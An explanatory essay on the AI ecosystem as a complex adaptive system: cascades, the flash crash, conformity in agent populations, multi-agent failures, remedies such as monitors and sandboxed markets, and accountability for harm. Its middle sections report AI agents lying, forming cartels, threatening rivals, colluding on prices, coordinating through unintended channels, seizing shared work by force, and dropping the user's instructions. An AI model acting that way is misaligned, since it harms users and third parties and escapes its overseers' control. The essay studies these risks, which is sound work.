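# The AI ecosystem as a complex adaptive system

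## What a complex adaptive system is and whether AI fits the definition

A complex adaptive system consists of many parts that interact and change their behaviour in response to one another, so that the whole behaves in ways no part does alone. Ant colonies, cities and financial markets are the usual examples. Some researchers now put artificial intelligence in the same class. They mean the AI ecosystem: AI models and agents together with the developers, users, companies, markets and regulators that shape them and that they shape in turn. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on its surroundings with little supervision.)

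Whether the AI ecosystem is a complex adaptive system matters for safety. If it is, some of its dangers come from interactions among its parts, and a developer who tests one model at a time will miss them. But the term is loose enough to fit almost anything with many parts, so it needs a definition that some systems would not meet.

### Complex, adaptive and merely complicated

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, start from a definition that Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, gave in 1962. A complex system has a large number of parts, and they interact in such a way that even someone who understands every part, and every rule by which one affects another, cannot easily work out how the whole will behave. Simon's definition covers complexity only. For the adaptive kind, Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*,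 draws on the computer scientist John Holland and later writers for five properties:

- Nonlinearity: effects are out of proportion to causes. A small push may change everything and a large one almost nothing.
- Emergence: the whole shows a pattern or ability that arises from interaction and is absent from the parts. Harm can emerge this way too, with no defective part anywhere.
- Feedback loops: an effect acts back on its cause, either amplifying it or damping it.
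- Adaptation: the parts adjust to what happens to them, including to rules that someone wrote to control them.
- Dependence on history: earlier events narrow what can happen later, and some changes are very hard to undo.

Paz contrasts complex adaptive systems with an aircraft engine. The engine has many interacting parts and takes great expertise to understand, but it is merely complicated, because an engineer can study the parts separately and predict fairly accurately how the engine will respond. Its parts also don't adapt, whereas a firm might change its behavior to get around an inspection.

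Paz calls this a difference in kind, but the distinction seems less sharp than that. Engineers design every part of a power grid, yet grids still black out in ways that no single component explains. A grid is complex in Simon's sense but adapts little. It helps to consider complexity and adaptation separately, because the evidence for AI is better for one than for the other.

### How the parts of the AI ecosystem adapt

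Each part of the ecosystem reacts to the rest:

- Developers respond to rivals, customers and regulators, whose choices settle which models people use, copy or ban. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, compare this to the selection pressures that decide which organisms survive.
- Companies that deploy AI adjust to the rules. Paz describes firms that spread functions across jurisdictions, or split a system into modules so that no piece crosses a regulatory threshold.
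- Investors move money toward applications that regulators treat lightly.
- Users pick from what a recommender system shows them, and the system then shows them more of what they picked.
- Regulators respond to failures and to politics. A US executive order of October 2023 placed reporting requirements on AI developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- Models are the odd case. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, but its output enters the public text on which developers train later models. Models therefore adapt to one another across generations more than within one.

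Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, argue from such facts that AI has the hallmarks of a complex system. They cite exponential growth in inputs (the computation used in training rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024) and abilities that appear without warning. A model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computation, but nobody could predict from that curve that GPT-3, in 2020, would learn new tasks from a few examples. They also cite feedback, as when an algorithm's house-price forecasts influence the prices it forecasts next, and cascades, in which a small defect in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it.

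Not all of these points bear on the ecosystem. A surprising ability in a larger model would be just as surprising if no other models existed, and fast growth is not a form of interaction. The claim about the ecosystem depends on the feedback loops and cascades, for which the evidence is mixed. Training on AI-generated data can degrade a model in some circumstances, but Kolt and colleagues also note that such data was central to DeepSeek R1, a successful reasoning model. The loop clearly exists, but whether it does damage depends on how developers handle the data.

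They draw three principles from this picture. Regulators should be able to act early and at scale. They should revise their rules as information comes in, which favours open-ended standards over detailed ones. And they should accept less complete evidence before stepping in where a risk could spread quickly through connected systems. The last principle rests on the claim that the harm from delay multiplies in a spreading failure, while the burdens of early safeguards often only add up.

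### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes others. Suppose that each failure causes *k* further failures on average. The first failure then causes *k* others, those cause *k*² between them, and so on. The expected total, counting the first, is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1.

| Average failures that each failure causes (*k*) | Expected total |
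|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no finite value in an unlimited network |

Raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.99, a 10% increase, makes the expected total ten times larger. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, though in a real network the total is capped by the size of the network unless someone intervenes sooner. A modest change in how tightly systems depend on one another can therefore turn a nuisance into a disaster, or the reverse.

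Cascades also vary widely around the average. If each failure causes a random number of further failures, following a Poisson distribution with mean *k* = 0.99, about 37% of first failures cause no others, even though the mean total is 100. A few very long chains account for the mean. An operator could therefore see many harmless incidents and wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

The formula assumes that *k* stays constant and that there is always another working part left to fail. Real operators may lower *k* by cutting connections or raise it by panicking. Kolt and colleagues offer no estimate of *k* for AI systems, so the formula shows how the danger depends on *k* but not how large it is.

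### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial market records are good enough to show how the vocabulary of complex adaptive systems applies to a real event. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Hammond and colleagues put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' timeline. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures tied to the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to climb, and by 3:08 the E-mini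 had nearly regained its earlier level. Over those 36 minutes, according to a 2014 draft of *The Flash Crash*, E-mini trading volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. The disruption also spread to other markets, where over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices 60% or more away from those of a few minutes before.

In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) blame the crash on the interaction of many trading algorithms from many companies. Kirilenko and colleagues used transaction records for more than 15,000 accounts to test whether the fastest traders behaved differently as the market fell. They picked 16 high-frequency accounts and compared, second by second, how the traders' holdings moved with prices. During the fall, the relationship was statistically the same as on the three days before.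 These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so an order for 75,000 was far beyond what they could absorb. The 2014 draft of the paper said that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The journal version omits that sentence, but still reports that these traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices dropped further.

The two accounts are compatible. Critch and Russell leave out the single large trigger, but it does not by itself explain a market with almost no buyers. A seller that ties its pace to volume sells faster when others trade more, and this amplifying feedback loop increased selling just as buyers were disappearing. The automatic pause, which the exchange had installed beforehand, acted as a damping feedback loop. Critch and Russell write that humans stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, but the timeline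 suggests that the pause had already stopped the fall.

The crash also shows emergence, since no trader was following a rule that called for one. It shows less adaptation than the term "complex adaptive system" implies. The high-frequency traders did the same thing all afternoon, which was part of the problem. Much of the adaptation came later, when regulators and exchanges around the world proposed transaction taxes and limits on the number of messages a trader may send.

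The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, unlike today's language models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) replaces them with language models in a simulated market. The simulation starts with a large sell program that lowers the price by 2.6%, with no attacker involved. With 200 agents running on a DeepSeek model, that dip became a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents it did so in 94%. Agents running on a Gemini model bought part of the dip, and it took 600 of them to produce a crash in 58% of runs. Agents running on a third model, Luna, did not trade on price changes alone and had no effect on the market. Because the market is artificial, the percentages are weak evidence about Wall Street. The finding that carries over is that the danger depended on how many agents were present and which model they shared, and testing a single agent would not reveal either effect.

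### Is the vocabulary more than a metaphor?

Claims about tipping points and emergence are easy to make, but they are useful only if they yield a quantity that someone can measure and a prediction that could turn out wrong. Experiments on populations of language models have begun to produce both, in very simple settings.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a study that *Science Advances* published in 2026, gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary letters. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents kept no memory, and the prompt never told them to agree. For every model but one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing the first letter followed the same curve:

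P(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *m* measures the balance of opinion, from −1 (all for the second letter) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (all for the first). The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. If a group is split 60 to 40, *m* is 0.2. With *β* = 2, an agent joins the larger side 69% of the time, which is more than that side's current 60% share, so the majority grows. With *β* = 0.5, the figure is only 55%, and the majority gradually disappears. The behavior changes at *β* = 1, which is a tipping point, meaning a threshold past which a small further change moves a system into another state.

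For a whole group to agree, *β* has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. In most models *β* falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes practically unreachable above a certain size. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group in the study. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the more capable ones could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

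The equation is the one physicists use for a simple magnet, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. This is good evidence that the vocabulary can be literal. But the agents, like a magnet, learned nothing, so the experiment involved little adaptation. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient" but not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The task had no right answer, no reward and nothing at stake. De Marzo also told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

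In a follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with real opinions. They measured the pull of the majority and each model's own leaning for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They used these measurements to predict when a group could stay stuck on a view its members would otherwise reject, and simulations supported the prediction. This could happen on more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% for ChatGPT. Whether a group got stuck depended on where it started, which is a measurable form of dependence on history. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, however, Gemma agents returned to renewables from every starting point.

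"Misaligned" here means only that a group departs from the view it would have reached from an even split, which need not be harmful. The paper describes small numbers of adversarial agents tipping a population, but its main illustration added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50. The group stayed in its new state after the 35 had left.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) came closer to adaptation by giving agents a short memory. Two agents meet at random and each names a word. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last three meetings and knows nothing about the wider population. Over many rounds, the population settles on a shared word, a convention that nobody chose for it. The researchers then asked what fraction of agents would have to always name a rival word to overturn the convention.

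In a population of agents running on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% was enough to replace one convention with another, while the reverse change needed more than 63%. For another pair of words, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. These values come from a mathematical model of very large populations, which the researchers checked against simulations. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was 25%. The stability of a convention therefore depends on the alternative, and questioning a single agent about its preferences would not reveal the threshold.

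The task is highly artificial. Every agent in a population runs on the same model, no word is better than any other, and the four models are fairly small, with public weights. Real populations would mix models, goals and people, and Flint and colleagues say that how these mechanisms work in such populations has not yet been established. No comparable equation exists for the wider ecosystem of firms and regulators, where the vocabulary of complex systems is still a hypothesis about where to look. Paz argues that the likeness between AI governance and other complex systems is "not merely analogical", but the data behind this argument are about engineering students dropping out of university.

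Even in the simple cases, one cannot infer that a whole system is safe because each of its parts is safe, though this inference is common. Hammond and colleagues make this point about networks, where a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. Their report applies the idea to groups of AI agents. Critch and Russell apply it to harm for which no single developer is responsible, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies it to societies worn down by many smaller harms.

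## Failures that arise between AI agents

AI agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts the failures of such systems by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination means that agents fail at a goal they share. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on the Indian rule (pull over to the left). Either rule works well if everyone follows it, but the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

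Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing a lake. GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, has language models share a resource such as a fish stock. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

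Collusion means agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Many German petrol stations began adopting self-adjusting pricing software in 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that it raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Distinguishing miscoordination, conflict and collusion matters because fixing one can make another worse. For example, a private channel that helps agents coordinate also helps them fix prices. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating, but they argue that conflict and collusion may get worse because those failures come from the agents' goals.

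### What makes these failures more likely

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, each of which can contribute to all three failures. Information asymmetries, problems of commitment and trust, and multi-agent security (attacks that exploit the links between agents) are familiar from economics and computer security. Network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency are closer to the idea of a complex adaptive system.

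Network effects here are consequences of how agents connect to one another, rather than the economic effect of a product gaining value as more people use it. One such effect is that errors build up as information is passed along. To show this, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or as humour, and answered the questions from the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

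That is a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. The percentages are of historical interest only, because GPT-3.5 is long out of date and a humorous version of a news story may drop details on purpose. The compounding still matters, because a model that lost 1% per rewrite would do the same damage after about 47 rewrites. Longer chains can therefore cancel out the gains from better models.

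The connections can also change, since agents may come to prefer dealing with other agents, which are quicker and cheaper than people. In one online forum, bots meant to enliven the discussion ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the human members. Many agents also run on a few underlying models, so a flaw in one model can cause a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once in the same way because they share a model, data or design.

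Selection pressures include training as well as the choices of developers and customers. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a game that rewards selfishness in the short run, and passed successful strategies on to the next generation of agents. Claude populations kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, while GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes a more recent case. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, the model lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training, together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

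Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep reacting to one another. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon drove each other's price for a biology textbook up to $24 million. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one bot always charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the other always charges 0.99 times. Neither rule looks absurd on its own, but together they multiply both prices by 1.3 × 0.99 = 1.287 each full round, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds. If the product of the two factors were below 1, prices would fall instead.

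Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, finds the best strategy under modest conditions when a single agent uses it, but several agents using it together can cycle through strategies without settling on one. In mathematical models, chaotic behaviour becomes more common as the number of learning agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos among leading AI systems in 2025.

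Emergent agency, in which new abilities or goals emerge in a group, is the most speculative of the seven factors and the only one without its own case study in the report. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that each only filter posts or raise engagement, but together shift the users' politics.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) partly tests whether a group of agents has abilities that its members lack. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and searched parts of the code that the separate agents had no instructions to cover. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about as many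 flaws for the same amount of text. The group divided up the work and built its own tools, which is some sign of organisation, but the experiment does not show a large collective ability that the members lacked.

Less controlled evidence comes from an incident that OpenAI researchers described in August 2026. Anderson recounts that OpenAI agents under test coordinated outside their assigned task through channels nobody had intended for them. Anderson also points out that developers' published safety tests rarely cover groups of agents.

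### Copies of one model make the same choices

In most of Anthropic's experiments, the agents in a group were nearly identical. In one, 30 agents running on the same model began work on a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose the same name. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

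Identical choices become a problem when agents compete for a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a shared system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents began sending requests about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Sending frequent requests makes sense for an agent acting alone, but it stops working when every agent does it. This run shows that the problem can occur, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often.

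In a pricing experiment, three to eight agents with instructions to maximise their own profit bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because in textbook price competition sellers with identical costs also converge on a price equal to their cost. A price that stayed well above cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report the margin. The German petrol data are stronger on this point.

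Agents in real use will have different instructions and histories, and not all will run on Claude. Anthropic expects them to vary more than its test agents did, but still less than people in the same situation.

### Does a shared model bring down a market?

If copies of a model make the same choices, a market in which most investors rely on one model should be prone to sudden collapse. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tests this by simulating AI agents that manage people's savings. The simulation uses 33 years of real returns on US shares and recent figures on the concentration of the AI model market.

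Kohli first asks how many independent investors the agents amount to, however many clients they serve. For a very large number of clients, the answer is

1 / [(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's personal circumstances, and *ρ* is the share of the rest that is common to all models. *H* measures market concentration as the sum of the squared market shares, so it equals 1 for a single provider and approaches 0 for many small ones. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide, which gives *H* = 0.66. With *h* = 0.4 and *ρ* = 0.48, millions of clients act like about two independent investors. Spreading the clients over more providers would raise this number to at most 3.5, because the models' views overlap so much.

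The simulation separates two kinds of market fragility: crowding, in which many clients rush to buy or sell the same individual shares, and index liquidation, in which agents sell across the whole market at once and drag down the share index. Kohli finds that concentration contributes to crowding but not to index liquidation. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed liquidation by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

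An agent with a high opinion of one share usually sells another to buy it, so agents that hold the same opinions move individual prices without much net selling. The net selling comes from automatic rules that reduce a client's holdings when prices become volatile or losses pass 15%. These rules react to the same market data, so they trigger at the same time. When Kohli varied their settings from client to client, liquidation fell by 52%. Adding slower sales and a cap on the agents' share of trading brought the reduction to 63%.

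Identical selling rules are also a shared design, so the result changes where the danger lies more than it removes it. It also doesn't show that shared models are safe. When Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal-sized providers. Concentration seems to matter most when the model itself is wrong or someone has tampered with it.

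Spreading clients over more providers also reduced crowding less than the headline finding suggests. Crowding fell by only about 5% when the agents traded boldly, and did not change measurably when they traded cautiously. Among bold traders, giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced crowding by 15%.

The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, so the similarity of their views is an assumption of the simulation. Other models of markets reach different conclusions. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, argue that agents can destabilise a market simply by representing its state in similar ways. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, model investors deciding whether to pull money out of a fund and find that the type of AI matters. Q-learning agents coordinate well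 but withdraw too much when there is a risk of default, while language models are less coordinated and harder to predict because their beliefs differ. That fits badly with the uniform behaviour Anthropic saw, which suggests that whether a shared model causes correlated failure depends on what else the agents share and what they are doing.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Perhaps these failures are just signs of immaturity. Anthropic compared several generations of Claude, and some of its results support this view.

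In the conflict experiment, three copies of a model each had instructions to translate the same program into a different programming language. At the start, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and recorded whether each conflict ended by force (one agent locks the others out), by passivity (all but one give up), by truce, or not at all. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

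In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts given to all four pointed to the wrong option, while the decisive facts were split among individual members. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on other models. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so discussion in the weaker groups mostly reinforced the misleading evidence. Mythos 5 was also the hardest to mislead when one of an agent's four sources was lying.

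In some episodes, however, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 first settled the conflict by force and only later reversed what they had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly. In the real world, an agent may not be able to undo what it did before the truce.

Agents can also fail the user by reaching a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over whose version of the program ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. This is far better than sabotage, but the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to follow.

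In the game-building experiment, the older models produced large amounts of conflicting code that never made it into the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided this by keeping to their own files, so they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of it accepted, though all the models produced poor games.

All these tests used copies of one company's models, which could bias the results in either direction. An agent may find it easier to understand a copy of itself, and may even reason that the copy will cooperate if it does, which Hammond and colleagues discuss as a possible route to cooperation. But in one of Anthropic's repeated games, all the agents turned on one another at the same moment because they thought alike. These tests don't show how Claude would fare among agents from rival companies.

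The prediction by Hammond and colleagues holds up only in part. Miscoordination has faded as they expected, but unevenly. They feared that conflict would get worse, but in this one setting it ended far more peacefully with the newest model. Anthropic doesn't compare model generations on collusion. Training may not reduce all of these problems at once. Anderson argues that an agent trained to defer to a group is easier to draw into collusion, while one trained to resist other agents may escalate conflicts or become harder for people to correct.

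### Remedies for groups of agents

Hammond and colleagues propose using a variety of models, releasing updates gradually and monitoring whole networks as well as single systems. Kohli's simulation suggests that varied providers limit the damage from one faulty model but do little about synchronised selling. Watching the agents' combined trades was more useful for that. An index built from those trades and public prices explained 56% of the variation in later liquidation across simulated economies not used to fit it, while the concentration of providers explained none.

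They also propose enforced pauses, for which the automatic halt in the flash crash is a precedent. Pauses are disruptive if agents trigger them often, and it is less disruptive to keep agents from acting in step than to halt them once they do. In Kohli's simulation, a strict cap on the agents' trading reduced liquidation by 59% on its own but was active on more than half of all days. A looser cap combined with varied selling rules and slower sales worked slightly better, and the cap was active on only 0.7% of days.

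*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), goes further and proposes designing the whole environment in which agents meet. It starts from the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might arise from many specialised agents that pass tasks to one another. Most safety work assumes instead that AGI will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release. In a network producing a financial report, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth assemble the text. Businesses have a reason to build such networks, because a cheap specialist is often good enough. There might be no clear moment when the network becomes generally intelligent, and so no obvious point at which to test it.

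The patchwork hypothesis is plausible but so far has little direct support. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. A patchwork adds less as single models become more capable. Anthropic's 45 agents found flaws at about the same rate as separate agents, which also gives the hypothesis little support. The proposed safeguards would be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong, because collusion and cascades don't require general intelligence.

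The proposal is a sandboxed market, where agents could reach the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure only through channels that people monitor. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before a high-risk task, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Small charges on each interaction would discourage floods of requests like those in Anthropic's queue, and circuit breakers would slow or stop trading between agents when activity rose suspiciously fast.

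Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Agents are valuable because they affect the real world, but every channel that lets them do so is a possible leak. Human checkers could not keep up with the volume of transactions and might be manipulated by a capable system. Safety checks also take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless buyers pay extra for certified safety.

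For these reasons they want four layers of defence: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. The layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous behaviour and the misses are independent, one case in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four miss the same cases, one in ten gets through. Some of the proposed monitors and judges are themselves AI systems and could share a blind spot with the agents they watch. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family.

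## Harm for which no single developer is responsible

Market rules and monitors for AI agents work only if someone has the authority to impose them. But some harm may come from many companies, agencies and users at once, with nobody able to stop it. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell classify societal-scale harms by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

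### Six types of harm

The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and branch through every condition that could produce it. Critch and Russell's tree has five yes-or-no questions about the people who created an AI technology. The first "no" determines the type, and five "yes" answers lead to Type 6.

1. Diffusion of responsibility: no unified group is primarily accountable for the technology.
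2. "Bigger than expected": the creators did not expect a major effect on society, as when a research prototype leaks.
3. "Worse than expected": the creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk.
4. Willful indifference: the creators foresaw harm and accepted it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
5. Criminal weaponization: creators outside government intended harm.
6. State weaponization: creators acting for a state intended harm.

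Critch and Russell's tree covers every case. They chose to sort harms by accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and whom a policy should target. They point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case, but nobody would learn anything from it.

Types 2 to 6 depend on what the creators expected or wanted. In Type 1 there may be no shared intention to examine, because the harm comes from how separately built systems interact, as in the flash crash. Type 1 is therefore the category that concerns complex systems. It is also the hardest to regulate, since there is no obvious company to sue or product to recall.

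### Predictions that make themselves come true

Critch and Russell illustrate Type 1 with two fictional stories. "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism" describes an amplifying feedback loop:

1. Scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about people from public and purchasable data.
2. Employers ask it whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year, and turn away those with high scores.
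3. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some steal to meet basic needs.
4. Police use the algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Unemployment predicts property crime, so they investigate and arrest more unemployed people.
5. People discuss the arrests on social media, the algorithm picks this up, and those arrested get even higher scores the next time they apply for a job.

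How much damage this does depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose two groups' arrest rates differ by *d* percentage points for reasons outside the loop, and the algorithm predicts whatever gap it saw last year. If each point of predicted gap adds *g* points to the real one, then

next year's gap = *d* + *g* × this year's gap.

When *g* is below 1, the gap settles at *d*/(1 − *g*). With *d* = 2 and *g* = 0.5, that is 4 points, twice what it would be without the algorithm. If the groups don't otherwise differ (*d* = 0) and the algorithm starts with a mistake, the gap halves every year and disappears. So an error can cause a lasting disadvantage only if *g* is 1 or more, but a weaker loop still enlarges a disadvantage that already exists. Critch and Russell cite research on how unemployment affects crime, but they don't estimate the strength of the whole loop.

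The story also fits Type 1 imperfectly. One team wrote the algorithm, so a reader could place the story under Type 2 or 3. But responsibility for the algorithm's use is diffuse, because employers and police each act on information that seems useful to them, and courts struggle to ban a tool that relies on publicly available data.

### The production web

In the second story, software that recommends profitable decisions improves until it manages companies' staff directly. Another version takes over engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Companies that keep people in central roles can't match their rivals' prices, so they either automate or fail. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing eventually trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. At first most people live better.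 But the web gradually depletes farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by the time people agree it is harmful, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down safely.

Critch had published earlier versions in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, governments demand better reporting, but countries with looser rules attract the automated firms, and stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. All three end in human extinction. Critch calls the underlying process "agent-agnostic" because it continues regardless of which companies or AI systems carry out each step. If competition drives the process, fixing or closing one company achieves little, because a rival takes its place. The three versions illustrate this idea but don't test it, since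 Critch chose the ending of each.

The argument depends on four premises: firms adopt AI because it helps them, competition shifts control to the faster automated firms, people fail to agree on when to slow down, and a closed loop of automated firms has no incentive to protect human welfare.

There is little doubt that businesses are adopting AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for the Australian government. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, they report that commercial agents are appearing in most industries. They also note that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, so some firms may adopt agents without deciding that they need them.

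### Does competition hand control to machines?

The second premise requires AI to be able to do most of a company's work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compared the AI's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026.

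The index doesn't measure the ability to run a company. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each project also came with a written brief and all the necessary files. A manager often has to work out what the project should be, persuade others to join it and wait months to learn whether it was a good idea. Mollick (2026) similarly notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research institute Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on its own work tasks, none met its standard for an employee.

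Even agents that can do the work may not be given control of it. Reid and colleagues found that companies gave agents narrow tasks and strict limits when those agents dealt with outsiders, because mistakes could damage the company's reputation or break regulations. Companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. The trade between automated firms that the story requires had therefore barely begun in mid-2026. Limits that exist because agents are unreliable will probably loosen as the agents improve, but those that exist because a company is legally liable for its agents could last much longer, even under strong competition.

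### Can people agree to slow down?

In the story, change comes so gradually that people struggle to act together against it. But in 2026, many people in the AI industry publicly asked for a slower pace. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter urging the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that governments have the power to block risky training and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

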